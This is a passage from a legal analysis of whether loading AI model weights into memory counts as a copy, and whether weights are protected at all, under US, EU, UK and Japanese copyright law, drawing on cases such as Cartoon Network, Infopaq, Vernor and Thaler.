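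The conflict therefore exists for data that last a second or two, and possibly somewhat longer, but it largely disappears for a program that stays in memory while people use it. Walker said he saw no reason to "quibble" with the holding that a program loaded into memory is embodied there, and he accepted that minutes were long enough. A year later, in *SimplexGrinnell v. Integrated Systems & Power*, a federal trial court in New York, which has to follow the Second Circuit, applied his opinion. It found that the plaintiff's software had been copied because it had been in memory for several minutes to several hours.

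The data in *Cartoon Network* were temporary because the system kept replacing them. An operator serving a model keeps the same weights in memory so that the machine does not have to reload them for the next request. This difference is the best reply to anyone who cites the case in defence of serving a model. A defendant who keeps weights in memory this way would need a court to go well beyond Walker's opinion and adopt something like Perzanowski's approach.

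### Japan's rule for volatile memory

A Japanese court had already gone further than Walker. In the *Star Digio* case (2000), the Tokyo District Court considered a satellite service that broadcast recorded music on 100 digital channels. Record companies argued, among other things, that the broadcasts reproduced their recordings in listeners' receivers, which held the music data in RAM while unscrambling and decompressing the signal.

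The court held that storing data in RAM is not reproduction, and it set no time limit. It reasoned that Japanese law lets authors control even a single private copy, but performances only if they are public, because a tangible copy may be used repeatedly in the future. In the court's view, data in RAM did not carry that risk because they disappear when the power goes off.

The court also relied on the rules for computer programs. Japanese law gave authors no general right to control the use of a program, although every use requires loading it into memory. Article 113(2) treated the business use of an infringing copy as infringement only if the user knew that the copy was infringing when he acquired the right to use it. The court reasoned that the legislature would not have needed to deem such use an infringement if loading the program were already reproduction. The record companies also cited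 the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which covers reproduction "in any manner or form". The court answered that the treaty does not define reproduction and so leaves the question to national law.

A paper published by SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, describes this view as the majority one in Japan at the time and traces it to a 1973 report by a government advisory council. It cautions that, strictly, the case does not deal with personal computers. The dispute was indeed about satellite receivers, but the court reasoned from ordinary computer memory and then held that the receivers' memory was no different.

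In 2009, Japan amended its Copyright Act to permit certain recordings that a computer makes while using a work, and a 2018 reform moved this exception to Article 47-4. The exception suggests that some storage in memory might otherwise be reproduction, though the legislature may only have wanted to remove doubt, as Congress may have with section 117(c) in the United States. *Star Digio* is therefore a less reliable guide to Japanese law today than it was in 2000.

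The court's reasoning also fits model weights badly. It assumed that data in RAM have no prospect of repeated use, but an operator may use one loaded set of weights for millions of requests. A court concerned with repeated use would probably find loaded weights more like data on a disk than like music passing through a satellite receiver, although all weights in RAM would be exempt if the only test were whether data survive a loss of power.

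### Which holdings of weights could be exempt

Under US law, the strongest candidate for data held too briefly to be a copy is the data in the temporary staging area in host memory. If the loader moves a model through this area in pieces and overwrites each piece within about a second, the area closely resembles Cablevision's buffers. The whole model passes through, so a court following Walker would probably find it embodied there, but no piece stays long enough to be fixed. The result could be different if the complete file stays in host memory after loading.

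An operator whose accelerator is too small for the whole model might load one layer at a time, use it, and replace it with the next. Walker measured how long each bit stayed in a buffer, not how long the system ran, so on his approach the weights might never be fixed even if the machine worked this way all day. The developer would answer that the same layers are loaded repeatedly, whereas each moment of television passed through Cablevision's buffers only once. That repetition could be one of the unnamed "other factors", but it is difficult to predict how a court would treat it.

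A provider might load a rarely used model, answer one request and unload it after 20 seconds. This case falls in the gap that the Copyright Office identified, and Walker's opinion does not settle whether the loaded weights count as a copy. Ellis's remark about seconds favors the provider, while the Office's test would favor the developer.

Weights that stay in accelerator memory for hours are copies under *Cartoon Network* as courts have applied it, but probably not under Perzanowski's approach. The machine needs them to run and the software loads them automatically, which both count against fixation in his scheme, though the operator does not delete them after each answer. Weights that stay for weeks fall within his exception. He also prefers to look at how a medium typically behaves, which creates a difficulty he had little reason to foresee in 2010. If accelerator memory in data centres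 typically holds the same weights for weeks, long storage is normal for that medium, and the presumption that memory is fleeting no longer makes sense there.

These arguments don't apply to a file on a disk, which is fixed under any interpretation. They would most help an operator who fetches weights over a network straight into memory and never saves them, because the developer would then have no durable copy on the operator's machines to sue over.

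## The view that loaded weights are copies the law often permits

EU and UK law count temporary reproductions as copies, so a court applying either does not have to decide whether 20 seconds in memory is long enough. Anyone who loads a model without permission therefore needs a statutory exception. US law also has an exception for loading, but it protects only people who own a copy of a computer program.

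### Temporary copies and the reproduction right

In December 1996, governments negotiating the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty in Geneva tried to agree on a worldwide rule for temporary copies. Article 7 of the draft would have extended the reproduction right to both permanent and temporary copies, while letting countries exempt some transient or incidental ones. The delegates could not agree on the article, so they dropped it and adopted a statement that the reproduction right fully applies in the digital environment and that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is reproduction. The sentence about storage passed only by majority vote, and the delegates did not define "storage". A model file on a disk is stored under any definition, but a country can still argue that weights in volatile memory are not.

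The EU legislated for computer programs in 1991. In *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited*, a UK Supreme Court judgment on web browsing, Sumption (2013) traces the rule for other works to a 1995 consultation paper in which the European Commission asked whether the reproduction right should apply to ordinary computer use, including "downloading into main memory". This led to the EU's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), usually called the InfoSoc Directive. Article 2 gives authors control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". If weights contain a protected work, loading them into accelerator memory falls within these words, however soon the operator unloads them.

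In March 2026 Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, took a similarly broad view of Article 2 in an advisory opinion, which does not bind the Court. The case came from Austria and concerned platforms such as YouTube, whose servers automatically copy whatever users upload. Rosati (2026), in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17*, reports that he considered these copies reproductions and thought it irrelevant, in principle, that they are "merely incidental" to showing the content to the public.

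Emiliou also advised that a platform with permission to show a work does not need separate permission for the copies technically required to show it. According to the passages reprinted in IE-Forum's *Technisch noodzakelijke serverkopieën bij platforms zijn reproducties* (2026), the platform's authorisation would otherwise be useless in practice, because copyright owners could sue over these unavoidable server copies. He limited this advice to the special EU regime for content-sharing platforms. A company licensed to run a model could still make a similar argument, since it must load the model to run it.

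The Court of Justice does not always treat a technical copy as a separate act. Its judgment of 16 April 2026 concerned the copies that streaming services let subscribers keep for offline use (Golunova, 2026, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*). According to Wolf Theiss' *The private copying exception under scrutiny*, the Court classed the service as communication to the public, not reproduction. The judgment is little help to someone running a model, because customers receive text and the weights are not communicated to them.

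### When a copy is transient

Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts a reproduction that meets all five of its conditions. The reproduction must be temporary, it must be transient or incidental, and it must be an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it in a network between third parties, and it must have no independent economic significance. Whether a technical copy is exempt therefore depends on the circumstances. Szpunar (2026) gave the Court the same advice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case about a chatbot's use of news articles.

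This list of conditions comes from the ECJ's *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), which concerned a Danish company that monitored newspapers for its clients. Infopaq scanned articles, converted the scans into searchable text, saved each keyword with the five words on either side, and printed the result. The Court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the system then deletes it automatically. The scans and text files might qualify, but the printouts did not, because they would exist until somebody decided to throw them away.

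A case about web browsers tested how strictly courts would apply this rule. A browser keeps a copy of each page on the screen and another in its cache, a store on the hard disk that newer material gradually overwrites. Newspaper publishers argued that these copies were not transient, because a user could switch off the computer and leave the cached copies there indefinitely, or keep a page open on the screen for as long as he liked. Sumption answered that such a user merely prolongs an automatic process and does not decide whether to keep a copy. He contrasted this with a user who downloads material, whose copies are "as permanent as he chooses to make them". The Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU, which reached the same result in *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014). SCL's *CJEU Judgment* (2014) reports that the ruling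 surprised nobody.

An operator serving a model can make a fairly good argument from this reasoning. Its software loads the weights automatically when the server starts and releases the memory when the server stops, so nobody has to delete anything. On this view, running a server for a month is like leaving a web page on the screen for a month.

The developer would reply that a page left open for a month is exceptional. Sumption called the publishers' examples "rather artificial" and judged copies by how a computer normally operates. Weights normally stay in memory for as long as the operator wants to sell answers, with no natural point at which the copy becomes unnecessary. The Court of Justice also reads Article 5(1) strictly because it is an exception to the author's rights. The developer probably has the better argument when a service runs continuously, and the operator probably does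 when the system loads a model for one request and automatically unloads it. The copy staged in host memory is even more clearly transient, if the loader clears it.

Calling the weights "incidental" does not avoid this problem, because Article 5(1) requires both transient and incidental copies to be temporary. Emiliou regarded the platforms' server copies as incidental but still denied them the exception because they could stay on the servers for a long time. Those copies were presumably on disks, so his opinion does not show how he would treat a long-lived copy that is lost when the power is cut.

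### What makes a use lawful

The Court of Justice has given "lawful use" a wider meaning than its ordinary one, so a company that breaches its licence may still meet this requirement. *FAPL v QC Leisure* (2011) included the case of Karen Murphy, who used a Greek satellite decoder to show English football in her pub without the Premier League's permission. The decoder held short pieces of each broadcast in its memory while processing it. According to Sumption, the Court reasoned that a use is lawful if the owner authorised it *or* if legislation does not restrict it, and no legislation restricted receiving a broadcast and displaying it in private. The Court also found that showing the matches to customers infringed the separate right of communication to the public, but this did not make the copies in the decoder unlawful.

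Applied to weights, the rule could permit uses that a developer has expressly forbidden. Copyright reserves reproduction, distribution and communication to the public, but not calculating with a set of numbers. If the weights are an ordinary literary work, a company that runs a research-only model for paying customers can argue that running it is a lawful use under the exception, whatever its contract provides. The developer could answer that the Court was protecting people who watch or read a work, and that selling a model's output is different. But the Court applied the same test to Infopaq's commercial monitoring in a second ruling in 2012, so a business purpose does not rule out the exception.

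*Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017) limits the Article 5(1) exception. Jack Wullems sold a media player with add-ons that led users to films and programmes streamed without the copyright owners' consent. The Court of Justice held that the exception did not cover the temporary copies in the player. It reasoned that buyers deliberately used a free and unauthorised source, and that streaming from such sources would usually reduce lawful sales. The Court relied partly on Article 5(5), which forbids applying an exception where it conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudices the owner's legitimate interests.

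*Wullems* is hard to reconcile completely with the earlier cases. In its second Infopaq ruling, the Court had said that a copy that meets the conditions of Article 5(1) automatically satisfies Article 5(5). Murphy's use was also unauthorised. One difference is that the Greek broadcaster had a licence to transmit the matches, while the websites in *Wullems* had no permission. A company that downloads weights from their developer and then breaks a use restriction is closer to Murphy than to a buyer of Wullems's player, because it obtained the work from a lawful source. But a court concerned about lost sales might be less sympathetic to the company if the developer sells a commercial licence for that use.

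### What makes economic significance independent

Nearly every copy of a valuable work has some economic value, so the Court of Justice asks whether the temporary copy has value beyond that of the lawful use it enables. In *FAPL*, the copies in the decoder gave viewers only the broadcast itself. In the second *Infopaq* ruling, the Court accepted that temporary copies can make a use cheaper or more profitable without acquiring independent significance. They do acquire it if the person who makes them is likely to profit from "the economic exploitation of the temporary reproductions themselves".

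Both sides can rely on this distinction. An operator would say that customers pay for answers, and that the loaded weights bring in no money apart from the use of the model. The developer would reply that the operator is exploiting the loaded copy itself, since it may use one set of loaded weights to answer millions of paid requests. The operator's reading seems closer to what the Court wrote, because the operator earns money only by running the model. The loaded weights would more clearly have independent value if an operator rented out access to the weights themselves, perhaps so that customers could inspect or copy them.

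### The separate rules for computer programs

None of this applies if the weights are a computer program. Article 1(2)(a) of the InfoSoc Directive leaves intact the EU's existing rules on programs, which are now in *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), known as the Software Directive. Article 4(1)(a) of that directive covers permanent and temporary reproduction of a program, and requires the owner's authorisation for loading, running or storing the program "in so far as" the act necessitates such a reproduction. This wording leaves open whether loading always makes a copy, but it is difficult to see how a computer could load a program into memory without making at least a temporary one.

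Article 5(1) of the Software Directive has its own exception, which allows a lawful acquirer to make the reproductions necessary to use a program for its intended purpose, unless there are specific contractual provisions to the contrary. The exception doesn't require the copy to be transient or limit its economic significance, so a lawful acquirer can keep a program in memory for years and earn money from it. This is much more generous on duration than the exception in the InfoSoc Directive.

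The directive is less generous about contracts, though it is inconsistent on how much less. "Specific contractual provisions" can override Article 5(1), but recital 13 states that a contract may not prohibit the loading and running necessary to use a lawfully acquired copy. In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the Court of Justice reconciled the two for error correction, which recital 13 also protects. It held that a contract may regulate how the user corrects errors but may not prohibit correction altogether. The same approach to loading would stop a developer from selling a model and forbidding the buyer to run it at all, but would probably let the developer limit the purposes for which the buyer runs it.

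UK law has the same two routes. Section 17(6) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 provides that copying any kind of work includes making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. Section 28A exempts some of these copies on the same conditions as the InfoSoc Directive, but expressly excludes computer programs and databases. Section 50C lets a lawful user copy a program where this is necessary for lawful use, unless the agreement governing that use prohibits the copying. UK courts developed section 28A alongside EU case law and are generally still guided by the rulings from before Brexit, although the higher courts may depart from them.

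An operator's legal position therefore depends heavily on how the weights are classified. If they are protected as something like a table of numbers, the operator has to show that the memory copy is transient, but may not need the developer's permission for the use. If they are a program, how long the copy lasts is irrelevant and the licence terms become decisive. If they are a database, EU law gives a lawful user the right to do whatever normal use requires, and a contract cannot remove that right. A separate dispute is whether the data a running program uses are part of the program. The CJEU's *Case C-159/23* (2024) touches on this in connection with variables in a computer's RAM.

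Loading a model once may require both exceptions. If the model's weights are a program and also contain a memorised novel, the operator needs the program exception to defend against a claim by the developer, and the exception for other works to defend against one by the novelist. Video game discs already combine programs and artistic works in this way.

### A memory chip as an infringing copy

The most direct UK ruling on working memory came from Sony's case against Gaynor Ball, who sold a chip called the Messiah 2. The chip let Sony's PlayStation 2 play unauthorised copies of games and games from other regions. Sony's claim depended partly on whether people would use the chip to make "infringing copies", which section 27 of the 1988 Act defines as articles whose making infringed copyright. Playing a game did not create a new disc, so Sony relied on the copy in the console's RAM. Ball's lawyer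 accepted that loading a game into RAM was copying, but argued that each copy lasted only a small fraction of a second, too briefly to make the memory chip an infringing article.

Laddie (2004), in *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors*, rejected the argument. The judge reasoned that a RAM chip is an article whether or not it holds a game, and that nothing in the Act requires it to keep holding the copy. He looked at the moment when the copy was made, and concluded that the chip "is only an infringing article for a short time". On this reasoning, a graphics processor's memory would become an infringing copy as soon as someone unlawfully loaded a protected work into it, and stop being one when the work was gone.

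This is almost the opposite of *Cartoon Network*, where 1.2 seconds was too short to make a copy. The two courts interpreted different statutes, and section 17(6) expressly includes transient copies. Because of Ball's concession, Laddie also did not have to decide, after full argument, whether loading into RAM is copying, although the words of the Act leave little room for doubt. He did not consider section 28A, which in any case does not cover the programs in the games. Ball's lawyer argued that the chip let people play necessary back-up copies of original games. Laddie answered that no back-up was necessary, because the discs were robust and Sony said it would replace damaged ones. He concluded that the copies in RAM were therefore unauthorised too.

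Laddie also accepted that the copying happens where the console is. Someone who plays a game abroad makes no copy that infringes UK copyright, even if the chip came from a British seller. Much the same should apply to a London company that runs weights only on servers in another country. The developer would have to sue over the memory copies under that country's law, or find some other infringing act in the UK.

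### The US exception for owners of a copy

Section 117(a) of the US Copyright Act allows the owner of a copy of a computer program to make another copy as "an essential step" in using the program with a machine, provided that the new copy is used in no other manner. Loading a program into memory is the standard example. Congress wrote "owner" where CONTU had proposed "rightful possessor". The change matters because software companies usually claim to license their programs rather than sell copies. In *MAI v. Peak*, the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the exception did not apply because MAI's customers were only licensees.

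*Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) is the Ninth Circuit's leading decision on whether a software user owns a copy or only licenses it. Timothy Vernor bought used copies of Autodesk's design software from an architecture firm and resold them on eBay. The court held that a user is a licensee if the copyright holder specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Autodesk had done all three, so the firm had never owned its copies. Vernor therefore could not resell them, and his customers could not rely on section 117(a) when they installed and ran the software.

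The Second Circuit had earlier paid more attention to what the user could do with the copy. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), William Krause, a consultant, had written programs for a company and left them on its servers when the relationship ended. He sued the company for modifying them. The court asked whether the company had enough of the ordinary powers of an owner, and did not insist on formal title. The company had paid substantially for programs written for its own benefit, kept them on its own server, and could use them forever or throw them away. Krause had reserved no right to take the copies back. The court concluded that the company owned the copies and could therefore rely on the exception.

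The operator of a downloaded open-weight model might own its copy under one of these tests but not the other. The operator keeps the file on its own disk, can delete it at will, and may have the right to keep it indefinitely, which supports ownership under *Krause*. The case is weaker because the operator has usually paid nothing and the developer did not make the model specially for it. Under *Vernor*, the answer depends mainly on the licence. A licence that bans commercial use and forbids passing the model on would make the operator a licensee. A licence that lets anyone redistribute the weights on the same terms restricts transfer much less, so it is harder to argue that the developer kept ownership of every copy. A very permissive licence may make the recipient an owner, but such a recipient rarely needs the exception.

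Section 117(a) also applies only to computer programs. In the EU and the UK, weights that are not a program can still fall under the exception for temporary copies of other works. The United States has no general exception like it, so an operator there would need a licence, a fair use defence, or an argument that the weights were not in memory long enough to count as a copy.

### A licensed host, a licensee in breach and a holder of stolen weights

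A company with the developer's permission to serve a model will seldom need any of these exceptions against the developer, because its licence will allow loading either expressly or by implication. A cloud provider that loads the model for a licensee has less legal protection, because it may be in the same position as Peak's technicians, working for a licensee without having a licence of its own. Section 117(a) lets an owner, but not a licensee, authorise someone else to make the necessary copy. In the EU and the UK, the provider would argue that it acts on behalf of the lawful acquirer, although the safest course is a licence that names contractors. Neither the developer's permission nor an exception for temporary copies protects the provider against a claim by a novelist whose book is contained in the model file stored on its disk.

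The outcome for a licensee who breaks a use restriction depends mostly on whether the weights are classed as an ordinary work or a program. If they are an ordinary work, *FAPL* gives the licensee a serious defence in the EU and the UK, provided that the copy is transient enough. If they are a program, section 50C does not protect copying that the agreement prohibits, and the EU exception is subject to specific contract terms and to the program's intended purpose. The licensee could invoke recital 13, but a ban on commercial use still allows it to run the model for other purposes. A developer suing in Europe may therefore prefer its weights to be classed as a program.

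In the United States, classifying the weights as a program gives the licensee a possible defence under section 117(a). The developer would rely on *Vernor* to argue that the licensee does not own its copy. If a court followed *Krause* and found that the licensee does, section 117(a) would excuse the loading, and the developer would probably have only a contract claim. The section's text does not require an owner to obey every promise in the licence, though the developer could argue that a forbidden commercial use is a use "in another manner".

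Someone holding stolen weights has the weakest case under every exception. They are not a lawful acquirer under the Software Directive or a lawful user under section 50C. If the weights are an ordinary work, *Wullems* makes it very difficult for someone who deliberately took them from an unauthorised source to rely on Article 5(1). The hardest case to decide is a hosting company that does not know its customer stole the model, because the Court in *Wullems* stressed that the buyers acted knowingly. Sumption read the earlier cases to mean that only the rules about reproduction determine whether a use is lawful. That reading would also help the host, because it suggests that a breach of trade-secret law would not by itself take away the exception.

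A thief in the United States who downloads weights to a drive he bought might argue that he literally owns a copy, because copies are material objects and he owns the drive. Section 109, which lets owners resell their copies, requires the copy to be "lawfully made", but section 117(a) does not. A court would be unlikely to excuse a second infringing copy because he owns the first, and section 117(a) would not cover the copy on the drive anyway.

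## The view that weights are not a protected work

All of these defences assume that the developer owns a copyright in the weights. If it owns none, an operator who loads the model needs no defence against the developer's copyright claim, and a court could reject that claim without asking how long the weights stayed in memory. A novelist whose book the model has memorised could still sue, because her claim rests on her copyright in the book.

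### Training and human authorship

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights in most cases. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is the law professor who, with Cooper, analysed the statutory definition of a copy.

Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have a good deal of control over how a model behaves. Developers choose the data and the training method, but a largely automatic and partly random process sets the billions of individual numbers. Nobody decides that an entry in the third layer should be 0.1 instead of 1.2. Researchers who want a model with a particular political viewpoint, for example, gather suitable text and update the weights until the model tends to express that viewpoint. Engineers can sometimes edit a specific behaviour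 directly, but training still determines most of what the model does. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work and to have actually formed its traditional elements of authorship. The Office compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think training a model is at least as remote from authorship.

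The comparison with a commissioned artist is imperfect, because an artist adds creative choices of her own and a training algorithm is only a tool. But a camera is also a tool, and in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. A developer could argue that its data and tuning play the same part. However, nobody can point to the developer's choices in the weights it wants to protect, the way anyone can see the photographer's choices in the picture.

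The leading appeal decision on machine authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Judge Millett pointed out that the Act treats machines as tools, whereas it normally protects a work for the author's life plus 70 years, lets an author's widow or children inherit certain rights, and requires an owner to sign a document to transfer a copyright.

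The decision rules out naming the training algorithm as the author of the weights, but a developer would probably name its own staff instead, because they built and used the algorithm. Thaler made a similar argument about himself, but the court did not decide it because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, because Millett wrote that it does not prevent protection for works made *with* AI, and an applicant can name the person who created or used the system.

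The Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. The Court can still take up human authorship in another case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*). Thaler had asked only about works to which no person made a direct, traditional authorial contribution, and a developer would deny that its weights are such a work.

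The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability is closer to the developer's situation, because it considers how much a person has to contribute. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It accepted that people can own any of their expression that remains perceptible in an output, as well as their creative arrangements and modifications of it. The report concerned model outputs, so it supports Henderson and Lemley only by analogy. But it suggests that a developer would have to identify human expression that survives in the finished weights, which is difficult when nobody can read them.

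A US developer may face this problem before going to court. As the D.C. Circuit explains, authors of domestic works generally have to register before they can sue for infringement, and under the Copyright Office's manual, staff are to refuse works that a human being did not create. The Act lets an applicant sue after a refusal, but the lawsuit would then begin with an argument about authorship.

### Function and the comparison with object code

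Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes processes and methods of operation from copyright protection, even if a human devised them. Henderson and Lemley think that weights are functional in this sense because they determine how a model turns an input into an output. The software cases on this point generally involved a defendant who copied one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest of a compatible product independently, whereas someone who downloads a model copies all of its weights.

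The developer could therefore compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. US courts treat literal copying of object code as infringement, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code has a human-written original, the source code, which a compiler translates into a form the processor can use. Weights are not a translation of anything the developer wrote.

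This view seems right, even though the developer's staff usually write the training code. That code contains the instructions for adjusting the weights, and the weights result from running it on a large amount of data. A person who writes a calculator program has a copyright in the program, but not in the sums it produces.

The argument that function dictates the weights is less secure, because training the same architecture on the same data from a different random starting point gives different weights that work about equally well. The developer could therefore call its weights one expression among many possible ones. But chance, not a person, selected these particular numbers, so this reply strengthens the objection that the weights have no human author.

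### Data selection, tuning and the program around the weights

A developer might rely instead on its choice of training data. US law protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents with enough creativity. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets qualify, because developers often start with Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available is not a creative selection. A few thousand tuning examples that staff picked by hand would be much more likely to qualify.

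Copyright in the tuning data does not necessarily extend to the weights. To be a derivative work of the dataset, the weights would have to be substantially similar to it. Training does not preserve the selection of examples in any recognisable form, and some examples may change the model far more than others. The developer could sue someone who copied its tuning data, but a person who loads the model has not obviously copied that selection.

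Henderson and Lemley also consider a trick in which a developer writes a text, trains the model until it memorises the text, and then claims that every copy of the weights contains a work it owns. They doubt that any developer would argue this in court, because authors and publishers make the same argument when they sue AI companies. The argument would at least avoid the authorship problem, since a person wrote the text. But it would depend on memorised text counting as a copy inside the model, which developers usually want courts to reject.

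The US definition of a computer program is more promising for the developer, because it includes instructions that a computer uses only "indirectly". Henderson and Lemley themselves describe weights as an artifact that "describes the series of instructions that convert inputs into outputs". An operator would answer that the weights are only numbers, and that the instructions are in the software that multiplies them. The word "indirectly" gives the developer some room to dispute this.

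Classifying weights as a computer program would not be enough to protect them. A program, like any other literary work, needs an author, and the more the weights resemble instructions for carrying out a procedure, the more easily an operator can argue that section 102(b) excludes them from protection. The classification would mainly affect which exceptions apply.

The developer could also argue that the weights are part of a larger program that includes the code for running them. Henderson and Lemley think this code is probably protected, but say it is usually simple and easy to replace. An operator who loads the weights with the open-source program vLLM does not have to copy any of the developer's code. If the developer deliberately made its weights incompatible with other software, Henderson and Lemley expect that users could lawfully reverse-engineer a substitute. Copyright in the whole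 program would also not give the developer rights over its unprotected parts.

### Computer-generated works in the UK

A UK provision could make up for the lack of a human author. Under section 9(3) of the 1988 Act, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. For a set of weights, that would presumably be the developer. The Act defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates in circumstances where there is no human author. Section 9(3) therefore requires the absence of a human author, which is the main US objection to protecting weights.

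The developer would still have to show that weights are an original literary work, perhaps as a table or a program. UK courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that test. According to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, the government's consultation found section 9(3) uncertain and little used.

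The UK's protection for computer-generated works may not survive. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* reports that the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, supported abolishing it. Osborne Clarke (2026) says the report contains no concrete policy decisions and expects the government to gather more evidence about computer-generated works. The protection remains in force unless Parliament repeals the section. If it does, the treatment of existing weights will depend on the transitional rules.

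### The EU database right

EU law offers developers another possible protection that does not require an author. Since 1996, the EU has given people who make a substantial investment in a database a separate 15-year right in its contents, known as the *sui generis* right. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, the lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva argues that this right may suit weights better than copyright.

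Sousa e Silva sees several obstacles to copyright in weights in Europe, though he thinks some can be answered. For example, high-level control of training might be enough to make someone an author. He thinks the functional nature of the weights is harder to overcome, because the Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. He notes that Chen, Slowinski and Gonzalez Otero also appear to reject copyright in models.

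To use the database right, the developer must show that the weights are a database, meaning a collection of independent materials that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. The Court of Justice considers materials independent if separating them does not affect their informative or other value. A computer can look up any single weight, but the number means nothing to a person. Sousa e Silva relies on *Verlag Esterbauer*, a later case in which the Court treated a topographical map as a possible database and considered the value of the extracted material to any interested third party. Since some people value weights, he thinks a weights file could arguably qualify as a database.

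People value weights as a set. Someone can still learn where a path runs from information taken from a map, but can learn nothing from one of the 1.8 billion numbers in Qwen-1.8B, because the model's ability depends on how the numbers work in combination. Weights therefore look much more like material that loses its value when separated.

The developer also has to show the right kind of investment. In *BHB v William Hill*, a case about British horse racing, the Court held that money spent on obtaining existing materials counts, but money spent on creating materials does not. Training is expensive, but it seems to create the weights. Sousa e Silva replies that weights represent information that already existed in the training data. He also suggests that the weights pre-exist because they are only numbers, but all digital data are numbers, so this would make the Court's distinction meaningless.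 His better argument is that training arranges existing information methodically, and that this may count as investment in *presenting* the contents of a database.

If the *sui generis* right did apply, it would fairly clearly cover loading the model. Article 7(2)(a) of the 1996 Directive defines extraction to include the "permanent or temporary transfer" of all or a substantial part of a database's contents to another medium. Loading a model transfers all of its weights from disk to accelerator memory, and the definition sets no minimum duration. The Directive also has no general exception for transient copies, so an operator could not defend itself by showing that its software promptly cleared the memory. The mandatory freedom to make normal use of a database, mentioned in the previous section, limits copyright in the database's structure. But the equivalent freedom under the *sui generis*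 right covers only insubstantial parts of the contents, and running a model normally requires all of its weights.

The Court of Justice narrowed the right in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) by requiring that the extraction threaten the maker's ability to recover its investment. A company that sells answers from a research-only model might well pose that threat, but a student running it at home probably would not.

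Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the database right, which excludes most American and Chinese developers unless an EU company in their group made the investment itself. Sousa e Silva thinks the right could help those who qualify to support open-source licence terms, and could cover models that other people have fine-tuned, as long as a substantial part of the original weights remains. But few developers can safely rely on it, because the argument that weights are a database is weak.

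### Variables in a console's memory

Case law on programs in working memory gives operators a further argument in Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024), usually called *Sony v Datel*, after Sony objected to Datel software that let players cheat in PlayStation Portable games. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, the software removed the limits on using a speed booster and unlocked drivers that players normally had to earn. It did this by changing the contents of variables, the values that the game places in RAM and uses as it runs, without changing Sony's code. Sony argued that this altered its program without permission.

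The Court held that the Software Directive did not protect those contents. The Directive protects source code and object code because people can use them to reproduce the program or create it later. It does not protect what the program does, or the elements through which players use its features. But the Court excluded variable data from protection only "in so far as" they do not enable anyone to reproduce the program or create it later.

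*Sony v Datel* concerns which parts of a running program are protected expression. It does not hold that loading a program into memory makes no copy. The referring German court had stated that reproduction was not in dispute, so the Court of Justice of the European Union declined to examine the InfoSoc Directive.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) applied the ruling in *Action Replay II* on 31 July 2025 and found for Datel. According to the official headnote, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2025), the variables' contents arise from the player's actions while the game runs. SKW Schwarz's *Action Replay II* (2025) advises software makers to rely mainly on technical protection and contracts to stop this kind of interference.

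On the same day, the Bundesgerichtshof gave a more cautious answer about advertisement blockers in *Werbeblocker IV* (2025). A publisher had sued the company behind an ad-blocking browser plug-in. When a reader opens a web page, the browser stores the page's HTML file in memory and uses it to build further data structures, which determine what appears on the screen. The blocker interferes with those structures. The Hamburg appeal court had found that storing the HTML file was a reproduction, but that the publisher had consented to it by putting the page online. It dismissed the rest of the claim because it considered the later structures temporary results of running the program.

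The Bundesgerichtshof sent that part of the case back because the appeal court had not dealt with the publisher's argument that browsers run on bytecode, an intermediate form of code from which they generate instructions for the processor. The judges thought that the bytecode, or the code generated from it, might be a protected program even though it appeared only in memory. They told the appeal court to consider whether the code allows someone to reproduce or later create the program, whether its text reflects an intellectual creation, and whether it is a sequence of commands that carries out the author's tasks. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* concludes that it is still unclear what qualifies besides source code and object code.

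### Whether weights resemble those variables

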